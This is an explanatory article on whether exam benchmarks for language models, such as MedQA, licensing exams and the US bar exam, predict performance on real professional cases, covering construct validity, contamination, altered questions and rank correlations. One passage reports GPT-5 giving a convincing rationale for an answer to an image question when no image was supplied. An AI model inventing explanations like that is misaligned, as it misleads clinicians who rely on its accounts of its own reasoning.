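# Exam-style questions and real cases in testing AI for professional work

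## Exam questions, written cases and real cases

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers and journalists have often described what such models can do by their results on professional exams, such as those that license doctors and lawyers. Exam candidates get a fully stated problem, but professional work more often starts from an incomplete file, an unclear request or a client who leaves something out. A high exam score therefore doesn't establish how well a model would do the job.

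Most of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. The best known in medicine is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years. Researchers had tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams in 60% of these papers, most often MedQA.

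Some early headlines overstated what the testing had shown. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) pointed out that no model had taken the actual USMLE, because its makers keep the questions secure. Researchers had instead used the makers' published sample questions or MedQA, whose questions come mostly from test-preparation websites. When Yaneva's team put 377 sample questions to ChatGPT three times each, it scored between 58% and 72%, where the pass mark is roughly 60%. It answered a fifth of the questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Scores have risen considerably since then.

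### One complaint in three forms

An exam-style question supplies all the facts the candidate needs and has one keyed answer. An invented example describes a 24-year-old woman who has had abdominal pain for 18 hours, which began around the navel and moved to the lower right side. She has a temperature of 38.1°C, tenderness on the lower right, a high white cell count and a negative pregnancy test. The candidate must choose the most likely diagnosis from appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy, kidney stone and gastroenteritis, and the keyed answer is appendicitis. Every fact either points to that answer or rules out another option, and a blind guess is right one time in four.

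A vignette is a short case written by a professional, who has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. A doctor might tell the same woman's story in a paragraph, add that she had a kidney stone two years ago, and ask what should happen next. The model has no options to choose from, so it has to come up with appendicitis itself. Graders need either a reference answer, which they treat as correct, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria (often weighted) for marking a free-form reply. Under a rubric, a reply might earn some of the points for naming the disease and the rest for calling a surgeon.

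A real case is a task taken from practice with its original records or request, including any gaps and contradictions. In the patient's hospital record, the triage nurse, who decides how urgently patients need care, typed "abdo pain 2 days, vomited x1, ?gastro", but the doctor wrote "since last night". Her temperature was 37.3°C, but she had taken paracetamol an hour earlier, which appears only on the medication chart. The radiologist could not see the appendix on ultrasound. Eleven pages concern an old kidney stone, and nobody has entered a pregnancy test.

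| | Exam-style question | Vignette | Hospital record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Only those that settle the answer | The relevant ones, perhaps with a false lead | Whatever staff entered, minus what they forgot |
| Order | Leads towards the diagnosis | A connected story | By time of entry and by department |
| Noise | None | Little | Old admissions, shorthand, contradictions |
| Options | Four or five | None | None |
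| Correct answer | One, fixed in advance | Reference answer or rubric | Often several defensible courses |

*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical test sets in a similar way, along two separate scales. One is the background information, which can be absent, precise, rich (with irrelevant material mixed in) or incomplete. The other is the form of the question, from true-or-false through multiple choice and short answers to open-ended. Separating the scales is useful because a test-builder can change one without changing the other. She can remove the answer options but keep the background information precise, or she can hide the facts and make the model ask a simulated user for them, which is a second model playing the patient. According to the work the paper surveys, scores on the same questions fall markedly when the facts are withheld in this way. An exam and a hospital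 file differ on both scales, so a drop in score from one to the other does not show which difference caused it.

### Two meanings of "predict"

The claim that exam scores predict results on real cases can mean that models score about the same on both, or that they rank in the same order on both. Suppose that models A, B and C score 90, 85 and 80 on an exam, and 60, 50 and 40 on real cases. The score gap, the difference between a model's exam score and its case score, is 30 points for A, 35 for B and 40 for C, so anyone who expected A to handle nine in ten real cases would be badly wrong. But the models rank in the same order on both tests, so a hospital that chose A for its exam score would still get the model that does best on real cases.

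If the case scores are instead 62, 70 and 65, the gaps shrink to 28, 15 and 15 points, but the exam becomes a bad guide for the buyer because A, its top scorer, is now the weakest on the cases. Rank agreement, the degree to which models that do better on one test also do better on another, has fallen. Researchers usually express it as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The correlation with the exam is 1 for case scores of 60, 50 and 40, and −0.5 for case scores of 62, 70 and 65.

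A score gap is also hard to interpret by itself. The cases may be harder than the exam questions for everybody, or the graders may be stricter. Without people's scores on the same cases, nobody can tell how much of a 30-point drop is specific to the model.

Alaa and colleagues ran a small comparison with hospital data. For each MedQA question, they took ten notes written by doctors in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan, and they tested seven models on both. All seven did worse on the notes. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA, with 54%, and first on the notes, with 48%, while GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the notes. The rank correlation across the seven models is about zero. The researchers also measured how often a model that had answered an exam question correctly got the matching real cases right. For GPT-4 the figure was 29%, against 28% over all the cases,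 so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting success on the real cases. It was slightly more predictive for Llama 3, at 56% against 48%. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, two patients who share a diagnosis may have little else in common, and all of these models are now old.

### What an exam measures in a person and in a model

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for things like depression that can't be measured directly. Alaa and colleagues illustrate it with a depression questionnaire. If the questionnaire asked mostly about sleep and appetite and not about low mood, its scores might still predict who falls ill, but it would be a poor measure of depression. MedQA is also unbalanced, with too many questions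 on diagnosis and too few on treatment.

Strictly, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same exam can support a conclusion about one kind of candidate but not about another.

For human doctors, exam scores do indicate something about later practice. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the licensing exam scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. They adjusted for the patient's age and illness and for other differences between doctors and between hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds that the patient died in hospital. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that would lower the death rate to roughly 2.5%, a small difference for any one patient that adds up over many. The study comes largely from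 the body that makes the exam, and it cannot show that the knowledge itself saved anyone. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018) found a similar pattern in Britain, linking weak results in postgraduate exams to later professional sanctions.

Part of the explanation is probably that the exam is never the only evidence about a doctor. Before practising independently, a candidate spends years on wards, where senior doctors watch her question patients, notice who looks ill and admit what she does not know. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical students in Britain sit both a multiple-choice knowledge test and a practical assessment, in which they respond to situations from medical practice. Knowledge and practical skill tend to grow together in people because the same training produces both, so a written exam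 can indicate a good deal about skills it does not test.

Nobody has shown that a model that passes a medical exam also has a doctor's practical skills. It may have learned the facts from textbooks and the style of question from practice papers without ever taking a history from a frightened patient. Sun and colleagues mention GPT-4's pass on the Japanese medical licensing exams. Some of the wrong options were ones a doctor must never choose, and the models in that test sometimes chose them. A single percentage doesn't show these errors, nor does it show under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. Sending home a woman with appendicitis loses one mark, and so does a slip about a rare enzyme. None of this proves that a model lacks the practical skills, but testers have to check for them directly, as supervisors have already done for a junior doctor.

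### The argument over exam benchmarks

The computer scientist Deborah Raji, with Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer, pressed the point in the medical journal *NEJM AI* in February 2025. They argued, as Science News reported in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, that exam benchmarks distract the field. Exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases and the judgement that those cases require. They cover one kind of task, while hospitals also want models to summarise conversations, write prescriptions and talk to patients. And they draw on what physicians know, with little from nurses or other staff. Science News also cites a review in which only 5% of studies of health-care models used real patient data. (The figure depends on which papers one counts: Alaa and colleagues found hospital data in 40% of the most cited ones.)

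Raji worries more about how people use the scores. She told the magazine that optimism that began with exam results is "now translating into deployments" with real patients. She wants researchers to build tests from interviews with clinicians, trial runs with real users and hospitals' own information about how staff use the tools. She also said that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how even real doctors perform. The Pennsylvania figures are evidence against that claim, but not against the narrower claim that the link between scores and performance is unproven for models.

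Defenders of exams reply that they are cheap, objective and repeatable. The medical AI researcher Qiao Jin notes that with a fixed set of options, simple accuracy is enough to score a model and no clinical expert has to read the answers. Anyone can put the same questions to later models. Raji concedes that an exam is an easy dataset to download and run. Alaa and colleagues have doubts about MedQA, but they expect benchmarks to remain the "most frictionless" way to evaluate new models because most researchers cannot try one inside a working health system. They propose that hospitals check public question sets against their own records, which could stay on site, and publish how well each set predicted results on real patients.

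Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, call benchmarks necessary but insufficient. They attribute this to unstated assumptions that the model receives complete information, that the information arrives in a single message, and that no human intervenes between the model's answer and the decision. They want each benchmark to come with a card listing such assumptions, so that a hospital can check which ones do not hold on its own wards.

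The defence is sound but limited. A cheap first screen is useful, and a model that fails basic questions should not be used with patients. But almost every leading model now passes medical exams, so the exams do little to help anyone choose among those models.

### The Spanish specialty exams

In October 2026, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues published *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*. They tested twelve configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two styles of prompt. The 839 valid questions, each with four options, came from the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. Average candidates scored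 between 56% and 65% on the three exams with published figures. All twelve configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, so the exams did little to distinguish the strongest ones.

People and models agreed only partly about which questions were easy. For 828 questions, the researchers could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the twelve configurations that did, and the correlation was 0.40. A ceiling effect could lower this correlation, because models' results hardly vary where they get nearly everything right. To test this, the researchers simulated models that found the same questions hard as people do but were better across the board. Even with the ceiling included, the simulation gave a correlation of 0.63. It also produced about 51 questions that most candidates missed and every configuration got right, compared with 147 in the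 real exams.

Surface cues, such as the length of an answer, do not obviously explain this. Always picking the longest option scores 34.6% on these exams, well above the 25% expected from guessing, which is a flaw in how people wrote the questions. But after adjusting for how easy candidates found each question, the researchers saw no clear sign that the models did better where such cues gave the answer away.

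The study bears on what can be inferred about ability from an exam score. An examiner who sees a human candidate score 90% has a fair idea of what that candidate will find hard, but the same expectations fit a model much less well. Each configuration ran only once, and the study includes no clinical work, so it is not evidence that the models would do badly with patients.

A larger German study had similar results. For *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with the institute that sets the exams and used 7,485 questions from 2019 to 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the exam that students take after their second year and 98.4% on the one after their fifth. On the text-only questions, the correlations between difficulty for students and difficulty for models were 0.32 and 0.33. (For ChatGPT in 2023, Yaneva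 and colleagues had found averages between 0.03 and 0.23.) The questions that at least two of the leading models got wrong were only moderately hard for students, who answered 56% of them correctly in the earlier exam and 63% in the later one. The researchers asked five models to describe samples of these questions without saying how they had chosen them. For the fifth-year exam, the models broadly agreed that the questions were about the right next step in a realistic clinical situation. That would fit Raji's complaint rather well, though a model's description of exam questions is weak evidence.

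### Contamination, missing information and ambiguity

García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test whether their models had been trained on the questions or close variants of them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall. The risk is high for MedQA. Cirkel and colleagues cite a check that found overlapping text for 99% of its test questions in one open training corpus. They value the German exams as a benchmark partly because the institute restricts access to the questions.

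Contamination is a fault in a test, but missing information and ambiguity are part of the work, and exam writers try hard to remove them. Information is missing when a sound answer needs facts that the model has not received and would have to ask for or look up. A request or record is ambiguous when it supports more than one reasonable reading, even if no fact is missing. A model can deal with a missing fact by asking one good question. Ambiguity is harder to handle because the model must first notice that there is a choice to make, and either reading looks complete.

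| | Medicine | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A licensing question and its key are on a revision website in the training data | The training data include a past bar exam essay with its model answer | The fix for the bug in the test is already public in the project's code |
| Missing information | Nobody has recorded whether a woman with abdominal pain is pregnant | A tenant asks whether she can end her lease and does not attach it | A user reports that "export crashes" and gives no version or file |
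| Ambiguity | "?gastro" may mean suspected gastroenteritis or a referral to gastroenterology | "Thirty days' notice at the end of a month" may fix when notice starts or when it expires | "Sort customers by name" may mean first name or surname |

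## Exam scores re-examined: the bar exam and altered medical questions

It helps to know what an exam score shows about the exam before comparing it with results on real work. Two famous results have been examined closely in this way. One is GPT-4's pass on the US bar exam in 2023, which newspapers reported as being in the top 10% of candidates. The other is the very high accuracy of recent models on medical exam questions, which several research teams have tested by altering the questions.

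### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

Most US states license lawyers through a bar exam, and many share one, the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, at a little under two minutes each. Six half-hour essays are worth 120 points, and two 90-minute "performance tests" are worth 80. In a performance test, the candidate receives a file on an invented client and a small library of legal sources, then writes a document that a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo. This part looks most like legal work, although these materials contain everything the candidate needs. Only the total counts, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. The pass mark varies by state from 260 to 273 and is most often 270.

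OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's bar exam score as 298, around the 90th percentile of candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. The legal software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre had run the exam, and they published their own account in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). They reported that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68% for the average student. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays, where 4 is generally a pass, and the performance tests. They put the total at 297, one point below OpenAI's figure.

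Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 some help with the written parts. They noticed that it answered more fully when shown one sub-question at a time, so they split up the questions and lightly reworded the pieces. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide it up alone.

The team had expected GPT-4 to do worse on the performance tests than on the essays, because the performance tests require candidates to set aside real law and rely only on the packet they are given. GPT-4 did equally well on both, which is weak evidence against the idea that models always do worse as tasks get closer to practice.

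### From the 90th percentile to the 45th

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles for total scores, and OpenAI's report cites no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a possible source in an early draft by Katz's team, whose footnote mentions an online percentile chart. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, which used to publish them for its own, similar exam. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

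February candidates are a poor comparison group because most of them failed the exam in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in February 2021 were repeating it. The middle score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's position against three other groups.

The first group was everyone who sat the July exam. GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile on the Illinois chart for that month.

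July has repeaters too, about 23% of candidates nationally, so the second group was people taking the exam for the first time. Nobody publishes the spread of their scores, and Martínez estimated it by assuming a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, follows from the pass rate in New York:

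σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who failed. His tables imply a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 35 points. That puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above average, ahead of 62% of first-time candidates.

Many of those people never became lawyers, so the third group was first-timers who passed. About 31% of first-timers score below 270. Without them, 69 of every 100 remain, and 31 of those 69 (62 minus 31) scored below GPT-4. That puts it at the 45th percentile, slightly below the middle of the people who qualified. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th, but its results and tables give the 45th, and so does this arithmetic.)

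| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In every comparison, GPT-4 did much better on multiple choice than on writing. The 15th percentile in the last row is the least reliable figure. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135, half the usual pass mark, on the written section. But some people pass with a lower written score by doing well on multiple choice, and GPT-4's written score of 140 would beat theirs. GPT-4's true percentile was probably somewhat higher.

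GPT-4's written score is itself uncertain. Official graders follow a detailed guide to each question, and before they begin they all mark the same 30 essays blind until their scores agree. GPT-4's graders were two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney. They knew whose work they were marking, and they compared it with "representative good answers" from real candidates. Only the exam board knows what marks those answers received. Other lawyers who saw samples blind gave equal or higher marks, which is some reassurance. Martínez calculates that losing nine points would move GPT-4's written work from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. It would still have passed, because in most states it would have failed only if the graders had been more than 28 points too generous.

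Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Accuracy was 70.9% when the prompt only asked for an answer and 79.5% when it began with several worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. So part of the re-analysis favours GPT-4, which scored higher with worked examples than in the published result.

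According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Nobody disputes that GPT-4 passed, and the recalculation looks right to the extent that a February sitting with many repeat test-takers doesn't show how a model compares with lawyers. The recalculation also lowers GPT-3.5 from about the 10th percentile to the 2nd, so GPT-4's improvement over it remains very large.

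Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence of legal ability. Candidates gain nothing professionally by scoring far above the pass mark, so many presumably don't try to. The exam also tests general principles rather than the law of any one state, and multiple-choice questions are nothing like the tasks lawyers do.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and the later bar results are hard to use. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, correctly answered 15 of 20 questions from a public sample booklet. With so few questions, its true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. By 2025 researchers were also training open models directly on bar questions, as in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), and a high score after such training is weaker evidence of general legal skill. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on the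 full exam. They would very probably pass easily, since such models score close to 100% on German medical exams.

### "None of the other answers"

The bar exam dispute was about how to interpret a score. In medicine, researchers have asked whether scores drop when the questions are changed slightly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them.

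In the invented case of the 24-year-old woman with abdominal pain, "None of the other answers" would replace appendicitis, and the other options would still be ectopic pregnancy, kidney stone and gastroenteritis. Her negative pregnancy test makes an ectopic pregnancy very unlikely. Pain that moves from the navel to the lower right is not typical of a kidney stone or gastroenteritis, so the right choice is "none". A model that diagnosed appendicitis before looking at the options would find it missing, but a model that picks the best fit among them might well choose gastroenteritis, which also causes pain and fever.

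Some questions failed the clinician's check because exams often ask for the best next step. If the keyed answer is an ultrasound scan and someone deletes it, a CT scan may become a reasonable choice, so "none" is no longer clearly correct.

Six models each answered all 68 questions in both forms, with an instruction to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are "reasoning models", trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

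| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's text attaches three of these falls to different models. The figures here come from its table and agree with The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.)

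The gap between the best and worst models grew from 15 points on the original questions to 41 on the altered ones. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but on the altered ones DeepSeek-R1 got 57 and Gemini 40. The overall order of the models changed much less, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the two versions. A buyer who used the original scores to pick a model would have done reasonably well, but would have badly overestimated how well most of the models would do on the altered questions.

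### What a fall in accuracy proves

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning has not changed. They conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar answer patterns. But the altered version requires a harder judgement, because the test-taker must decide whether every remaining option is bad enough to reject, rather than which option fits best. A medical student who thinks appendicitis is likely and gastroenteritis is possible will get the original right but may hesitate over the altered one.

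Even people who reason well would therefore probably score somewhat lower on the altered questions, but nobody gave them to doctors or students for comparison. A model may also have learned from practice exams that "none" is rarely correct, which would be a flaw, but a different one from being unable to diagnose appendicitis.

The falls in score are not good evidence of memorisation either. If a model had memorised the keyed answer, that answer's absence would be a strong hint to choose "none". It seems more likely that the weaker models picked the most plausible option listed. This could matter in practice when a referral letter suggests two wrong diagnoses, but it may matter less when nobody has suggested any.

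More direct evidence comes from the MIR, the medical one of the four Spanish specialty exams. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four fairly small open models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. The three larger models' scores would have ranked between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough that almost every specialty was still open. The researchers then asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and a fifth model compared these reasons with doctors' published commentary. In 13% to 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, the model had rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason.

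In one of these questions, a former smoker with chronic lung disease has newly clubbed (swollen) fingertips. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, correctly chose lung cancer. But it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that this disease does not usually cause clubbing, though it is a classic cause. A model with that sort of gap in its knowledge can still get an ordinary question right, but it is more likely to go wrong when the question depends on ruling out every other option. The percentages are rough, because no doctor checked the marking and the marking model sometimes misread negatively worded options, which made the rates look worse.

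Exams also give candidates little reason to admit doubt. The MIR awards three points for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate with probability p of being right gains on average

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

points by answering, so answering pays whenever p is above 25%. Even among the tenth of answers that each model was least sure of, 30% to 45% were right, and none of the models would have gained by leaving blanks. If a wrong answer cost nine times what a right one earned, which is not far-fetched for some clinical decisions, answering would pay only above 90%. The models were poorly prepared for that. Their average confidence was between 91% and 99%, while their accuracy was between 62% and 76%.

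All six of Bedi's models are now old, and The Decoder pointed out at the time that stronger reasoning models already existed. A larger test followed in 2026. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered about 26,000 exam questions for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff, and tested 21 models. They used four kinds of change:

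- "None of the answers is correct" replaced the keyed option.
- The options disappeared, and the model had to write its own answer.
- The model had to list every true statement in a set.
- The model had to list every correct option.

The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones.

Those figures combine all four changes, and part of the fall comes from lower odds of guessing correctly. A blind guess is right one time in five when the model picks one of five options, but only one time in 32 when it must say which of five statements are true and gets no credit for a partly correct list. On the other hand, strict human marking of the written answers might have produced a larger fall, because in a sample of 743, the model that did the marking accepted 270 and medical experts accepted only 220. The Polish results show that high multiple-choice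 scores in 2026 still depend a good deal on the format, but we can't tell from them how much of the loss is due to weak reasoning.

### Missing images and an exam too new to memorise

Another way to test a score is to remove information the question supposedly requires. Microsoft researchers did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), with six leading models and six medical benchmarks that combine text with images such as scans. The models often chose the correct answer even without the image, and trivial edits to the prompt also changed their answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to explain an answer it had given without the image, it produced a convincing rationale. Newer models were sometimes as fragile as older ones, or more so, despite their higher scores.

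Lasik and colleagues found a similar sensitivity while preparing their Polish tests. Their earlier instructions included a sample answer to show the required format, and models were more likely to choose the letter in the sample.

A model may answer correctly without the image because the written description gives the diagnosis away. A good doctor could then answer without the image too, and the fault lies in the test, which is supposed to measure whether a model can read a scan but doesn't. The invented rationale is more worrying, because in a hospital the right response to a missing scan is to ask for it.

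The Spanish study measured the effect of images directly. Two of its models answered 171 MIR questions three times, once with the correct image, once with no image, and once with an image from a different question. Gemma-3-27B scored 67.8%, 69.6% and 67.3%, and MedGemma scored 62.6%, 64.9% and 63.2%. The correct image changed 13% to 20% of the answers, but it turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. More than half of the questions were answerable from the text alone, meaning that the model got them right all three times.

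The models may have seen the questions during training, which could explain results like these. Developers usually check for this by searching the training data for matching text. For the bar exam, OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each question and found no exact matches. This kind of search would miss a reworded copy. Matches also don't always raise scores. On the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, the search flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4 did worse on those (64%) than on the rest (84%).

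An exam held after a model's release is a stronger control, because the model cannot have trained on the questions. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used the most recent MIR, which took place on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models. The earlier exams had been online for years. If the models had been relying on memory, their accuracy should have fallen on the new exam, but it rose slightly, by between 1.2 and 4.9 points. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, went from 75.6% on the exams of the previous seven years to 76.8%.

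This makes large-scale memorisation unlikely for these four models, but it does not rule out a small effect. The new exam had only 194 usable questions, so each score is uncertain by about six points either way. It may also have been easier than the earlier ones, which could hide a modest drop in scores. Comparing human candidates' results from year to year would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorisation. A new exam also repeats the topics and style of old ones, which is why people study past papers.

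The result also shows that an exam score can mislead for reasons other than contamination. The models that scored well on unseen questions did no better when given the images, and they sometimes rejected wrong answers for bad reasons. Testing on new questions can't reveal either problem. New questions also soon become public, as the January 2026 ones have, so they can't serve as the same control for models trained afterward.

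## Medical exam scores compared with results on clinical tasks

Altering the questions or waiting for a new exam can reveal a lot about an exam score, but both methods compare exam results only with other exam results. To learn whether the score predicts anything about clinical work, researchers have to compare how a group of models ranks on the exam with how the same models rank on clinical tasks. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, made what they describe as the first systematic attempt. They searched for studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that had tested at least three models on a clinical task, and found 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies.

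Some of those studies counted correct answers, and others asked doctors to rate the replies. A percentage can't be compared directly with a rating, so Kim and Yoon compared the models' rankings instead.

### Rank correlation across 168 studies

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. An invented example with five models shows how the formula works.

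| Model | Exam score | Exam rank | Doctors' rating (out of 5) | Rating rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 3.7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 4.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 3 | 4.0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 79 | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 70 | 5 | 3.1 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6. Seven of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both tests. The exam separates the three good models from the two poor ones, but the doctors placed its top scorer third.

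The real figure for MedQA, 0.588, is very close to this. Kim and Yoon calculated it by averaging the correlations for each clinical task, giving larger tasks somewhat more weight. They also report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.520, which means that about 76% of pairs were in the right order on MedQA, compared with 50% expected by chance.

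Medical exam scores predict each other much better than they predict results on clinical tasks. MedQA scores have an average correlation of 0.809 with scores on eight other medical question sets, and a correlation of 0.948 with scores on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

How well MedQA predicted clinical results depended heavily on the task:

| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
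|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

Information extraction means finding specific facts in a clinical text, such as the size of a tumour. The text contains the answer, so a test of medical knowledge is little help in predicting how well a model will do. This fits the small comparison by Alaa's team, in which the order of seven models on MedQA was unrelated to their order on doctors' notes. "Overall management" covers longer-term decisions about a patient's care, which a single exam question can hardly represent. The figure for answering patients is based on only seven tasks, though an Oxford study of members of the public who consulted chatbots also found that MedQA scores predicted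 performance poorly.

MedQA predicted clinical performance best among the 15 tests that Kim and Yoon examined, but only by a small margin. GSM8K, a set of maths problems for schoolchildren, had a correlation of 0.540 with clinical performance, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, had a correlation of 0.524. Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so much of MedQA's predictive power may come from measuring this general ability rather than from its medical content.

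### Biases in both directions

Quizzes from textbooks and medical societies supplied 22.8% of the "clinical" results in this analysis, and specialist board exams supplied another 16.2%. Well over a third of the comparison is therefore between one exam and another, which raises the average correlation. MedQA's correlation with the board exams is 0.76.

Vignettes made up another 38.6%. Some were based on real patients or published case reports, and others were written by models. Scores on the vignettes have a correlation of 0.54 with MedQA scores, which would probably be lower if the tested models had to find the relevant facts in a full record.

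Kim and Yoon break down 94 tasks by source, which allows a rough correction. Excluding the board exams and quizzes leaves 55 tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.50. Excluding the vignettes as well lowers the average to about 0.44, but leaves only 21 tasks, most of them from a miscellaneous group.

About 66% of the results came from multiple-choice questions. The correlation is 0.60 for those results and 0.55 where experts rated the answers, so the large share of multiple-choice questions raises the overall correlation only slightly.

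Other features of the data lower the average correlation. The average task compared only 3.6 models, and small groups make a relationship look weaker than it is. If two tests have a rank correlation of 0.79 across a large population of models, and scores follow a bell curve, random groups of three will average only about 0.64. Small groups also make individual results unreliable. With three models and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and random ordering would produce 0.5 or higher half the time. An average of nearly 0.6 over 94 tasks is not luck, but the result for any one task means very little.

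For this reason, 0.588 and 0.809 aren't quite comparable. Kim and Yoon calculated MedQA's correlations with the other medical question sets from 54 to 112 models at a time, which avoids the problem. The 0.76 for board exams is a better comparison because it comes from the same kind of small groups as the other clinical figures. By that standard, the correlation is about 0.2 lower for vignettes than for exams.

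Kim and Yoon also had to guess which version of a model some studies had used, since papers often don't specify it. Wrong guesses would usually weaken the correlation.

Missing exam scores are not a serious problem for MedQA. Across the nine medical question sets, 42.4% of the scores were unavailable, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from each model's other results. Such estimates add no information beyond those results, so they tend to blur the differences between tests. But Kim and Yoon had real MedQA scores for 129 of 138 models, and the correlation without any estimates is 0.603.

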